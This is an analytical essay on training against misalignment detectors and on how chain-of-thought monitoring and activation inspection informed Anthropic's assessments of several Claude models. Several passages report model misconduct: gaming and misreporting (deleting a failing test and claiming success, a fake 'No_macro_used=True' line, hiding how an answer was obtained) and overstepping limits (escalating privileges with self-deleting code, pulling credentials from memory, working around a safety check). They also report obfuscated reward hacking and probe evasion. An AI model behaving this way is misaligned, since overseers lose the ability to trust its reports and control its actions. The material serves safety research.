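where λ is the weight of the penalty. The training algorithm changes the model's weights in whatever direction raises the reward. The detector score can fall because the fault has gone, or because the fault no longer leaves the trace that the detector reads, and the penalty shrinks equally in both cases. If the fault also raises the task score, as cheating on a programming test does, a model that keeps the fault and loses the trace earns more than an honest one. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

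Training that removes the flaw itself makes a model less likely to be flawed before anyone runs the check. But if training removes only the trace that the check detects, flawed models become about as likely to pass as sound ones. By Bayes' rule, passing is then almost no evidence that a model is sound.

Training on a measure weakens premise 3, that the methods do not all fail in the same conditions. Reasoning text and activations are informative largely because training judges a model's outputs and mostly ignores how the model produced them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that both can contain information that training rewards a model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. Once the reward also depends on the reasoning text or the activations, they differ less from the outputs in this respect, and methods that used to miss different flaws may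 begin to miss the same ones.

Behavioural tests can lose value in the same way. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) warns that training a model on staged opportunities to misbehave, or on similar examples, might make it better at recognising such tests.

### Four uses of a detector

A developer can train on a detector, select among finished models with it, use its alarms to diagnose and repair faults, or keep it for a final check. These uses differ in how much information about the detector reaches the training process.

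Training on the detector passes the most information about it to the model, because the detector's score can affect the reward in millions of episodes, each of which changes the weights slightly. Selection passes on much less: choosing one of eight finished models by its score conveys at most three bits (log₂ 8), and their training did not push them towards a low score.

How diagnosis and repair affect the detector depends on what staff do after an alarm. If they find that a faulty grader was rewarding the model for cheating and fix the grader, they have removed a cause of the fault. If they try one change after another until the alarm stops, they are training on the detector slowly and by hand. A final check keeps its original error rates because the developer uses the result only to decide whether to release the model. However, an alarm at that stage comes after the developer has paid for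 the whole training run.

### Discarding a model or adjusting it

Suppose that half of a developer's candidate models are sound, and that a detector passes 90 per cent of sound models and 20 per cent of flawed ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 450 sound and 100 flawed ones pass, so a model that passes has an 82 per cent chance (450/550) of being sound. If a candidate fails, the developer can discard it and train a new one by a different method. The new candidate comes from the same population, so if it passes, it also has an 82 per cent chance of being sound. On average, the developer has to train 1.8 models to get one that passes.

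The developer could instead adjust the training of the 450 models that failed until they all pass. Fifty of these were already sound. Suppose the adjustment repairs a share *r* of the 400 flawed ones and only hides the flaw in the rest. All 1,000 models now pass, and the proportion that are sound is 0.5 + 0.4*r*.

| Share of detected flaws that the adjustment repairs | Probability that a passing model is sound |
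|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 70% |
| Four-fifths | 82% |
| All | 90% |

Adjustment works better than discarding only if it repairs more than about four-fifths of the flaws the detector found. Every model passes the detector in every row of the table, so the detector can't show which row applies. A developer who kept using the original error rates would report 82 per cent whatever the true figure was.

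MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, made this argument with less favourable numbers. In his example, only 10 per cent of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards models that fail until one passes, the probability that it is aligned rises to 50 per cent. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the probability to stay at about 10 per cent. The 50 per cent can be calculated from the numbers in the example, but the 10 per cent is a judgement based on his assumption that every misaligned model that fails the test needs only a very small change to its weights to pass while remaining misaligned.

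He compares the two strategies to two ways of finding a French speaker to give money to. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence will probably turn up a real French speaker, but advertising the sentence and the prize in advance will probably turn up a passer-by who has looked up the translation.

MacDermott concedes that selection can't make up for a poor detector. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

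His calculation also treats each new candidate as an independent draw. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his essay, objects that successive attempts share data, staff and ideas, so each failure should lower the developer's estimate of the next candidate. In the extreme case, the 1,000 candidates in the first example are equally likely to be all sound or all flawed. A model that passes at the first attempt still has an 82 per cent chance of being sound. But the chance falls to 36 per cent if the first candidate fails and the second passes, and to 7 per cent if two fail before one passes. A developer who reports only the final pass therefore leaves out failures that could reverse the conclusion.

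### How many repairs a check survives

Most developers would rather repair an expensive model and repeat the same check than discard the model. How far they can trust a later pass depends on how often the repairs work. The table below starts with the same 1,000 candidates and assumes that repairs after each failed check fix a given share of the flawed models. It also assumes that a model that is still flawed has a fresh 20 per cent chance of passing the next check.

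| Share of flawed models fixed by each repair | Sound if it passes the first check | Sound if it first passes the second | Sound if it first passes the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 36% | 7% |
| 10% | 82% | 53% | 40% |
| 25% | 82% | 69% | 65% |
| 50% | 82% | 85% | 86% |

A check does not stop working after a fixed number of rounds. If each repair fixes at least 44 per cent of the flawed models, a pass on the second check is as reassuring as a pass on the first. If repairs seldom work, a pass is little better than a coin toss after just one retest, because most of the models being retested are flawed and each retest gives them another chance to pass.

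These figures optimistically assume that no repair makes a flaw harder to detect. Staff who know what the check measures may favour changes that affect its result, even without meaning to. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a validation set in this way, but says experience in machine learning shows this is a much smaller problem than overfitting in training. That experience comes mostly from tasks such as image classification, where the model gains nothing by deceiving its testers.

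### What happened when researchers trained on detectors

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect on reasoning text in 2025. They had a monitor read a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning and penalised the model when the text revealed a plan to cheat on its task. They separately recorded whether the model actually cheated and used that record only for evaluation. According to Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, the reasoning text changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. When a model keeps cheating but its reasoning no longer reveals it, the outcome is known as obfuscated reward hacking. A developer who had only the monitor's reports would have concluded that the training had worked.

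Cundy and Gleave then asked whether training on a probe always ends this way. They assembled about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a probe on 5 per cent of them. In the scenario they simulated, cheap reviewers prefer lies that they don't recognise, and answers flagged by the probe go to expensive reviewers who can tell the difference. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, lies score 2 − 3*t* on average, which is less than the score for a truthful answer when *t* is above one-third. Above that level, a model can score more by lying than by telling the truth only if it favours lies that the probe misses.

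Some models learned to do that. When models tried out their own answers and learned from the scores, more than 85 per cent of answers could end up deceptive while evading the probe. But the same method produced honest models when the probe caught a high enough share of lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. When models learned from a fixed set of answers instead, which gave them little room to explore, deception stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

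A developer can therefore influence the outcome, but has to accept more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave could raise their probe's detection rate from about 35 per cent to 99.8 per cent only by letting the false-alarm rate rise from zero to 25 per cent, and every false alarm takes up an expensive reviewer's time. They could also check whether a model had become honest, because they knew which answers were lies. A developer who trains on a probe because nobody can recognise the lies cannot check this.

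The experiment covers a narrow case. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and had already had some training in honesty, and every lie contradicted something written in the prompt. The probe read the activations of a fixed copy of the original model rather than those of the model being trained. The results show that a model can learn to give answers that a probe misses, but not whether it would learn to change its own activations.

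Papadatos and Freedman, whom Cundy and Gleave cite, also report a favourable result. They added a sycophancy probe to the score used to choose the best of several answers, and sycophancy fell. Choosing among answers puts less pressure on a probe than reinforcement learning does, so this is weaker evidence about full-scale training.

### The case for training on internal signals

The reply to MacDermott uses the same Bayes' rule but disputes his conclusion. The important quantity is the probability that the released model is sound, which depends on both the share of sound models that training produces and how well the test separates them from flawed ones. Training on a test can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the test useless, provided it raises the share of sound models enough. In the first example, it is worthwhile when the adjustment repairs more than four-fifths of the detected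 flaws.

The reply also describes how that could happen. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake good values, so a penalty could shape the values themselves. Once the model is more capable, the same penalty might only teach it to pretend. If values tend to persist once a model has them, a developer who refuses to train against the detector early on misses the best opportunity to shape them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise argues that training against imperfect proxies for good behaviour can help produce it. Ordinary safety training already does this with human ratings, which are also an imperfect proxy.

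Discarding models is also expensive. If a training run cost $10 billion, the reply's figure, a developer who needs 1.8 runs on average to get a pass would spend about $8 billion on models it throws away. Few companies would do that repeatedly. A company that can afford only one run will probably have to release or repair whatever it gets, so how often training produces a sound model matters more to it than how good the final test is.

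Training on one detector and holding back another is a compromise. If the adjustment repairs half of the detected flaws, 700 of the 1,000 models will be sound. A second detector with the same error rates, which played no part in training, would pass 630 sound models and 60 flawed ones, so 91 per cent of the models that passed would be sound. Using both detectors only to discard models would raise this to 95 per cent, but the developer would need an average of 2.4 runs instead of 1.4. The extra run may be justified when a flawed model could cause catastrophic harm.

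Both figures assume that the two detectors make independent errors, and the 91 per cent also assumes that training on the first did not weaken the second. The second assumption is doubtful if both detectors rely on similar traces. Two probes fitted to the same labelled examples may well fail together, while a probe and a behavioural test have less in common. Researchers could measure how much training against one detector weakens the others by planting flaws in models, training the models against that detector and counting how often the others still catch the flaws that remain.

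Developers can also refit a probe to the activations of the newly trained model. This restores its accuracy only for faults that someone can label correctly in the new model, and training may have made those faults harder to recognise. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that detectors could be useful for developing ways to remove misalignment, by iterating or even training against them, and that more robust detectors would be more useful for this. The experiments so far support the point about robustness, but they don't yet show developers how to tell in advance whether a detector is robust enough. This is a strong reason to keep at least one good method out of training altogether.

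### What laboratories let training see

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read it. The guidelines do recommend training on observed behaviour, by tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test environment. They also recommend tracking evaluation awareness and setting thresholds that block further progress, which is closer to selection.

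OpenAI also monitors activations during training. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Pausing a run doesn't select for models that evade the classifiers, but if staff respond to each alert by changing the training until the alerts stop, the absence of alerts gradually becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

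Companies have broken the rule on reasoning text by accident. Anthropic disclosed that its reward function had access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research reports that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that an earlier, separate error exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. These disclosures weaken any argument that relies on what Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning, although Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on that reasoning.

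Checking for such errors need not take much work. Redwood suggests that someone could have looked at 100 random samples of what the reward function received. With an error rate of 8 per cent, the chance that none would be affected was about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have included no affected episode at least 99 per cent of the time. For large numbers of episodes, Redwood proposes automatically altering the reasoning text and checking whether the grade changes.

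Redwood praised OpenAI at the time for seemingly keeping reasoning text out of its training. OpenAI later built a system to search past runs for the same mistake. It found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training of its recent models, including 1.5 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that serious damage was unlikely, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant. That score measures how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone.

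Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise cause. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected episodes, and graders marked it down only then. That would be 15 in a million episodes overall, too few to change the average grade, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The monitorability score might not change either, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same. Redwood thinks it is plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3 per cent, that the training suppressed such statements.

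Modern training runs are so large that such small effects are hard to dismiss. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 per cent of them were in affected episodes, and the reasoning changed the grade in 1 per cent of those, the pressure would still have covered 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran several experiments, and all but one exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any affected released model did. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially, but a habit of occasionally admitting to bad aims might disappear faster.

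Training can also shape a model's reasoning indirectly, even when the reasoning text is hidden from graders. Redwood points out that rewards for outputs can affect the reasoning that precedes them, and that companies train new models partly on text written by older ones, whose reasoning may already be misleading. It thinks either effect could plausibly be larger than that of accidentally grading a small share of the reasoning.

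Developers therefore have to measure whether reasoning text remains informative, whatever rules they follow. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scale does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. This is reassuring about the average, but an average can hide a decline on tasks that a model can do with little written reasoning. OpenAI has since published test data and code so that other developers can report the same measure, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A published score can become a target, so developers would need to keep these tests out of training as well.

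Outside assessors are beginning to examine how OpenAI trains its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. It will have access to selected training data and records of interventions during training. These could show whether a measure that now detects no problems influenced training.

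## What internal inspection added in the assessment of released models

Developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic's recent cards cover both behavioural tests and studies of activations, so readers can compare what staff learned from each. Unlike most of the experiments above, this work concerns models that people use, with flaws that nobody planted. But the company built the tools, chose which transcripts to examine and decided what to publish, and outsiders without the weights can't repeat the analyses.

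### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared the features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different stages of training and found a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. Suppressing the related directions changed some of the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such an experiment. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described a test. In one pair, the first prompt described the model being tested in a simulated conversation with a user, and the second described it only as having a conversation with a user. During the alignment tests, the researchers steered the model away from the directions derived from these pairs. Any interference with activations might change behaviour, so they also steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving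 at a station and a train leaving it.

Only one of the four test-related directions, the one from this pair, had much effect. When the researchers suppressed it, the model mentioned tests less often. It also cooperated more with users who wanted to do harm and with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive. The model still almost never misbehaved in scenarios designed to tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Its scores on biology questions did not change, so the researchers found no sign that it had been hiding knowledge during tests.

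Anthropic offers two explanations for the extra cooperation. The model may refuse some harmful requests partly because it suspects a test, in which case it would help real criminals more often than it does in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also help it refuse in real use. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but reading the model's activations during real attempts at misuse might. If signs of suspicion also appeared then, the second explanation would be more likely.

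The suppression was also incomplete. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers sampled activations at 50 random points in each response and had another model describe them in words. They counted the model as aware of the test if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, awareness was very common before the suppression and still fairly common afterwards. But the measure is sensitive to error. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test at 2 per cent of points, and these errors were independent, the measure would count 64 per cent of unaware responses as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

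Behavioural tests had given a good picture of Opus 4.6, and the internal work gave a reason to trust its record on misuse somewhat less. Anthropic released the model and reported that none of the problems it found affected the decision to release it.

### How often Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, contains a more detailed study of unverbalized awareness. The company's main behavioural test was an automated audit with 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. In each session, an investigator model played the part of users and tools, and a judge model scored how Mythos Preview behaved. The researchers set aside scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. In the rest, they applied an activation verbaliser just before each of Mythos Preview's replies and checked whether the verbaliser's description referred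 to a test.

| What the researchers counted | Signs that the model recognised a test |
|---|---|
| Turns in the audit | None in 83.0%, ambiguous in 9.4%, present in 7.6% |
| Separate conversations ("branches") in the audit | Unverbalized awareness in about 29% |
| Whole audit sessions | Some latent awareness in a majority |
| Turns in ordinary coding sessions | Latent awareness in 7 of about 2,700, or 0.3% |

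In most of the turns where the verbaliser suggested that the model was aware of a test, the model did not say so, and anyone reading only the transcripts would have missed that awareness.

The first three figures differ mainly because a longer stretch of conversation has more chances to contain an aware turn. If every turn independently had a 7.6 per cent chance of being aware, a four-turn conversation would contain at least one aware turn 27 per cent of the time. The figure for whole sessions is probably inflated, because some sessions ended with a "debrief" in which the investigator discussed the evaluation more openly. The card's list of key alignment findings describes the 29 per cent as a share of transcripts, but the figure matches the detailed result for branches.

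The coding sessions served as a check for false alarms. A turn in the audit was nearly 30 times as likely to show awareness as a turn in real use, which suggests that the verbaliser was responding to something about the tests. But staff were mostly asking for help with code, while the audit included threats to shut the model down and the discovery of crimes. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations with such high stakes might also produce more signs of awareness, so real conversations on the same subjects would have made a better comparison.

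Even if these readings are imperfect, they let testers compare how a model behaves when it seems to recognise a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. Several kinds of scenario, including those about shutdown, produced especially high rates of unverbalized awareness, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on them. Partly for this reason, the company judged that it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. It considered a rate of 29 per cent low enough to support that judgement, but didn't say what rate would have been too high.

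That reassurance depends on the verbaliser detecting most of the awareness. The company's second instrument, a probe built from prompts that did or did not describe a situation as a test, gave little evidence that it does. The probe was noisy, and its readings correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. Both were meant to measure the same thing, so at least one of them probably measures it badly.

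The researchers had more confidence in cases that both tools flagged. In one, a simulated user of an illegal online marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The transcript alone looks like a refusal on principle, but the internal reading makes it less clear whether the model would also have refused a request it took to be real. A model can still recognise a test and refuse for the reasons it gives.

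Suppressing test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview was a more direct check. It moderately increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The small rise in the average deception score came from slight changes in the judge's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did under normal conditions.

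Anthropic had included an audit of this kind in a 24-hour review in February, before it let staff use the model as an agent on company systems. The review, which involved about a dozen sets of tests, found no evidence of coherent bad aims, and Anthropic approved internal use. The audit missed the worrying conduct later seen in pilot use, which Anthropic attributes partly to the difficulty of imitating long sessions on networked computers. Suppressing awareness could not help with that, because it only changes how a model responds to the scenarios it is given.

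### Telling an accident from a cover-up

After the misconduct came to light, the researchers used the same tools to examine what the model had represented internally at the time. In one episode, an early version had to estimate a quantity without reading the database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted that figure without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error it reported, writing that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

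The model's written reasoning was already strong evidence of concealment, and its activations added evidence about how the episode began. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it accessed the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating and privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation then became active as the model chose its margin of error.

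The evidence for an accident is weaker than the evidence for concealment because it relies on the absence of certain features. Elsewhere in the card, the verbaliser repeatedly indicated that the model was thinking about a grader, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for this. The researchers suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. The autoencoder could equally have lacked a feature for searching with an improper purpose. The card also contains a second account, apparently of the same episode, in which the model used a prohibited method and then tried to solve the question independently while making sure that its answer wasn't too accurate.

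Internal evidence added more when the model's conduct had an innocent explanation. In another session, an early version lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code into a configuration file so that the code would run with greater privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a comment that this would keep later comparisons between files tidy, which is a plausible reason. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as the model wrote and ran the code, and the verbaliser described the deletion as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

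The two tools do not always support the same conclusion. In a third session, an automated safety check stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and breaking rules were active, but the verbaliser's description suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An investigator with only the feature labels could easily have accused the model of knowingly doing wrong.

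Hindsight is a problem in all these cases. The researchers knew what the model had done before they read its activations, and it's easier to find a sinister feature in a transcript that already looks sinister. To measure its effect, researchers could mix such transcripts with similar but innocent ones and have someone classify them from the activations alone.

Automated monitoring found clear cases of this kind of concealment in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, all from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to misconduct seen in use, and found no clear case in the final version. It therefore relied largely on behavioural evidence to find and fix the problem, while the internal readings helped staff decide what kind of misconduct it was.

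### Problems found during training

Inspection had a more direct effect on training. The researchers chose autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, and periodically measured them on samples of the model's training transcripts. They flagged any transcript where a feature's peak strength was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those with an ordinary explanation, such as a story in which a character lies. Staff then read the most worrying groups.

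In one flagged episode, the task required the model to delete some files, but a bug had removed the tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, and while it considered doing this, a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, so a check on the result alone would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones. The company says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, and never used the feature readings as a training signal. These fixes are the clearest example in the card of staff changing something because of internal evidence, although the company doesn't say how many problems it fixed this way or how many it would have found by reading transcripts.

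Without the later filtering, such a system would be a poor detector of rare misconduct. If the same threshold flagged 1 per cent of coding sessions and one session in a million contained a cover-up, at most one in 10,000 flagged sessions would contain one.

The verbaliser also found signs that the model was thinking about how graders would score its work, though the model did not write this down. In one episode, the task prohibited macros, small programs that automate steps in a document. The model used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The line did nothing, and the verbaliser described it as a trick to mislead automated checks. In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.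 The verbaliser referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of the points in the transcript.

A careful reader could have noticed the false line and the missing file without any internal tool. The internal readings suggest a motive, which matters because a model that misunderstands its instructions needs different training from one that is trying to fool a grader. But the researchers did not test whether these thoughts about graders influenced what the model did. The instructions in the second episode also mentioned the reward for passing tests, so the model would be expected to represent grading to some degree.

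### What the tools could not explain

The steering experiments on Mythos Preview's misconduct were hard to interpret. In one session, a user wanted the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

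When the researchers weakened this feature, the model stopped considering the search and tried ordinary methods. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase in a feature produced more misconduct and a larger one produced less. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. At low strength, they may make the model consider the act, and at high strength, the disapproval may stop the model from carrying it out.

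A developer therefore can't assume that turning down a "bad" feature will steadily make a model safer. The experiments on test awareness used only one steering strength, about the highest that left the model's output looking normal, so they don't show whether the effect would grow, shrink or reverse at other strengths.

The researchers were also surprised to find that steering the model towards emotions such as peaceful or relaxed made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. They tested this by taking real coding sessions in which an early version had done something destructive, cutting them off just before that point and having the model continue. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotions tended to be more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in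 similar sessions. Researchers probably would not have found this link from transcripts. It suggests that getting the model to reason in writing before it does anything hard to reverse could reduce destructive actions, which developers can test by behaviour alone.

The researchers could not use the tools to explain how training had produced the misconduct. They compared the finished model with the version from before it learned to act as an assistant. Cheating on tasks and going beyond instructions had become more common, while concealment and destructive actions had become slightly less common. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. A much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour, sometimes turned up examples that had rewarded something very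 similar.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Internal evidence cast more doubt on the behavioural results for Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report, the model mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts in the standard audit, but suppressing its awareness of tests increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved this before the release and said it needed further work.

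The company also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of its assessment. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the model as listing the suppression result among the concerns that had received most attention inside the company. Staff therefore knew about the finding, took it seriously and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since deception under artificial steering is not the same as deception in use, but an unexplained warning from the model's internals did not delay the release.

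The results for the next model were similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that suppressing test awareness increased cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception and important omissions. In many of the affected transcripts, the model identified a problem in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. Suppression had mainly made earlier models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The company tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested may make Opus 4.8 modestly more honest and thorough.

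The experiment had serious weaknesses. The steering made the model's output measurably worse, and this impairment alone might keep a model from carrying a concern from its reasoning into its answer. The irrelevant directions also reduced mentions of tests and increased misconduct, though mostly by less than the test-related directions did. One irrelevant direction reduced mentions of tests about as much as the test-related ones, and another damaged the output so badly that the researchers left it out of their comparison of output quality. Some of the apparent effect of awareness may therefore come from steering in general.

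The internal readings were more useful for judging how realistic the tests were. The researchers used the same directions as probes to compare the audit with employees' real coding sessions. Simulated sessions based on real ones resembled real use most closely, but only about 30 per cent of them scored at or below the median for real sessions. If the probes could not distinguish the two, that figure would be about 50 per cent. A developer could use such scores to choose or improve test scenarios, even if the model never mentioned that it was being tested.

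Anthropic also gave an AI investigator a set of interpretability tools and had it look for transcripts in which the model's activations conflicted with its stated reasoning. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that wasn't there. The model invented a description, never mentioning in its reasoning that the image was missing, but a feature for missing attachments was active. From the transcript alone, this looks like an ordinary hallucination. The activation suggests that the information was available and the model failed to report it. Anthropic calls this knowing dishonesty, though not necessarily strategic. A feature's label is weak evidence of what a model knows, so it would also be useful to ask the model directly whether it had received an image.

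### Monitoring the reasoning of Opus 4.8

Reading the reasoning text would be enough to find a problem if the model reliably wrote the problem down. Anthropic measured this in two ways. It measured controllability by telling models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, and counting how often they succeeded. A model that can't obey such rules is probably less able to hide things on purpose. Controllability was highest in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and much lower in Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured monitorability by giving models mathematics and physics questions with known solutions and checking how often their reasoning mentioned the method needed for a correct answer. Opus 4.8 was about as easy to monitor as other recent Claude models.

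The activations suggested that the written reasoning still omitted some of the model's reasoning about graders. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and used a natural-language autoencoder to look for such reasoning. It appeared in about 5 per cent of episodes, including some in which neither the instructions nor the model's output had mentioned grading. In about 0.5 per cent, the model seemed to be considering how to exploit the grader. A separate review of written reasoning had found speculation about how to satisfy graders in ways that departed from the task's purpose in only about 0.1 per cent of episodes.

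These percentages are not directly comparable because they come from different samples and use different definitions. The 0.5 per cent depends on how the researchers worded their instructions to the judge, and includes cases that they considered harmless. The 5 per cent could be too low, since the researchers examined only some points in each transcript. But the company concluded that reading the chain of thought may not be enough to monitor leading models for awareness of graders. That conclusion affects the choice of methods for later models, even though it didn't prevent the release of this one.

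An outside critic of the Opus 4.8 card argues that some of its reassuring conclusions go beyond the evidence, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. If the activation readings are correct, a monitor that reads only the reasoning text misses much of the model's thinking about graders. If they are wrong, the tool meant to cover this gap is unreliable. Low controllability makes deliberate hiding less likely, but it provides little evidence about thoughts that never reach the text.

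The critic makes a similar argument about suppression. If the model really is more honest when it suspects a test, its scores overstate how honest it will be in use. If the change came only from disturbing its activations, the experiment hasn't measured the effect of awareness, and the company can't use it as reassurance.

This is a strong objection to treating the result as good news, though both possibilities can be partly true. The best available estimate of the effect of awareness is the difference between the effects of the test-related directions and those of the irrelevant ones, most of which were smaller. That estimate is rough because there were only a few irrelevant directions, and one of them matched the test-related directions on mentions of tests. Running many more irrelevant directions, chosen to damage the output by the same amount, would make it more reliable. For the readings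 about graders, researchers could check whether the flagged episodes contain more actual exploitation than similar unflagged ones.

The critic also points out that earlier Claude models did much of the judging, which leaves room for shared errors. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs provided some independent evidence from the model's behaviour, but the internal findings had no comparable outside check.

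### Warnings and release decisions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, places its study of the model's internals in a section called "Reliability of this assessment", next to a check for deliberate underperformance on dangerous tasks. It thus treats inspection mainly as a way to judge how far to trust the behavioural tests. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk very low. The reasons in its summary include the automated audit, on which Opus 5 did better than any earlier model, and the monitoring of internal use, which found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses, but the summary cites no finding from the model's activations.

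Anthropic did not report stopping or postponing a release in any of these cases because of what it found inside a model. It kept Mythos Preview from general release, but attributes this largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which behavioural tests had shown. The internal evidence helped Anthropic fix problems in training, raised doubts about how realistic its tests were, and helped explain misconduct that staff had already seen. With Claude Mythos 5, too, internal readings suggesting that the model recognised its reckless actions as transgressive helped explain conduct that was already visible.

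This has at least two possible explanations. The readings may not have been alarming enough, which would be consistent with the models' good behavioural results. Or the tools may be too unreliable for a company to delay an expensive product on their evidence alone. The Opus 4.7 result fits the second explanation better, because it was worrying and unresolved, and a change in behaviour under steering has several possible causes. A developer could reduce this ambiguity by deciding before the tests what result would delay a release and what further evidence would then allow it.

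OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving serious alerts during training comes closer to such a rule, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It suits a training run better than a release, because staff can pause and restart a training run. It works only if false alarms are rare enough that staff keep obeying it.

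## How safety cases and regulation combine the evidence

Anthropic weighed several kinds of evidence before each release, but it did not publish in advance how it would combine them. A safety case is a written report that combines the evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use, meaning that its risk is acceptable, though not necessarily zero. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers do the same.

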